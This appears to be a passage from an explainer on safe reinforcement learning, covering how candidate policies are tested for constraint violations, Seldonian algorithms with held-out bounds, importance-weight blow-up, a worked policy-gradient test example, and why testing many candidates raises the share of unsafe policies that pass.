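When episodes share a cause, such as a worn motor, violations tend to cluster. At a 2% violation rate, the expected number in 100 episodes is still two, but having none and having many are both more likely than if the episodes were independent. A designer who cares about a whole month of operation can define the month as one episode and limit its total cost, although each test episode then takes a month of simulated time.

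### Building the test into learning

Some algorithms test a candidate policy on held-out data and return it only if it passes. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed a family of these called Seldonian algorithms. They typically split the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate policy and the other to compute a high-confidence bound on that policy's unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

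The held-out data can come from an older policy, so nobody has to run the candidate before it passes. The algorithm weights each recorded episode by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the older policy. These weights can vary widely. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the older policy to take each recorded action, an episode of 100 steps gets a weight of about 13,800. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate, and the bound becomes very loose.

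Lu and Yi's policy-gradient method checks a candidate policy by running it on new episodes. In one simulated problem, where the violation rate could be at most 13%, they trained with a stricter limit of 12.3%, randomly picked one of the 250,000 policies from training, and tested it on 602,267 episodes. The observed violation rate was 12.62%. Adding a fixed margin of 0.175 percentage points gave an upper bound of 12.79%, so the method accepted the policy. Its true rate was 12.60%, which is above the training limit but below the original one. A Clopper–Pearson bound on the same count would have been about 12.69%, so a smaller test would probably have been enough.

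A trained policy needs testing even when its training data carries a guarantee. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) select recorded episodes for an agent to imitate, and use 200 labelled episodes to certify that few of the selected episodes exceeded the cost budget. They measure the resulting policy's cost without certifying it, because an agent that imitates safe episodes can still make mistakes.

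They also point out that the share of issued certificates that are wrong can exceed the stated error rate if few candidates earn one. The same can happen when policies are tested by counting violations. Suppose a designer tests 100 policies on 149 episodes each, and 90 of the policies have p just above 2% while the other 10 have p = 1%. On average, about 4.4 of the unsafe policies and 2.2 of the safe ones pass. About two-thirds of the policies that pass are therefore unsafe, even though each unsafe policy has less than a 5% chance of passing.
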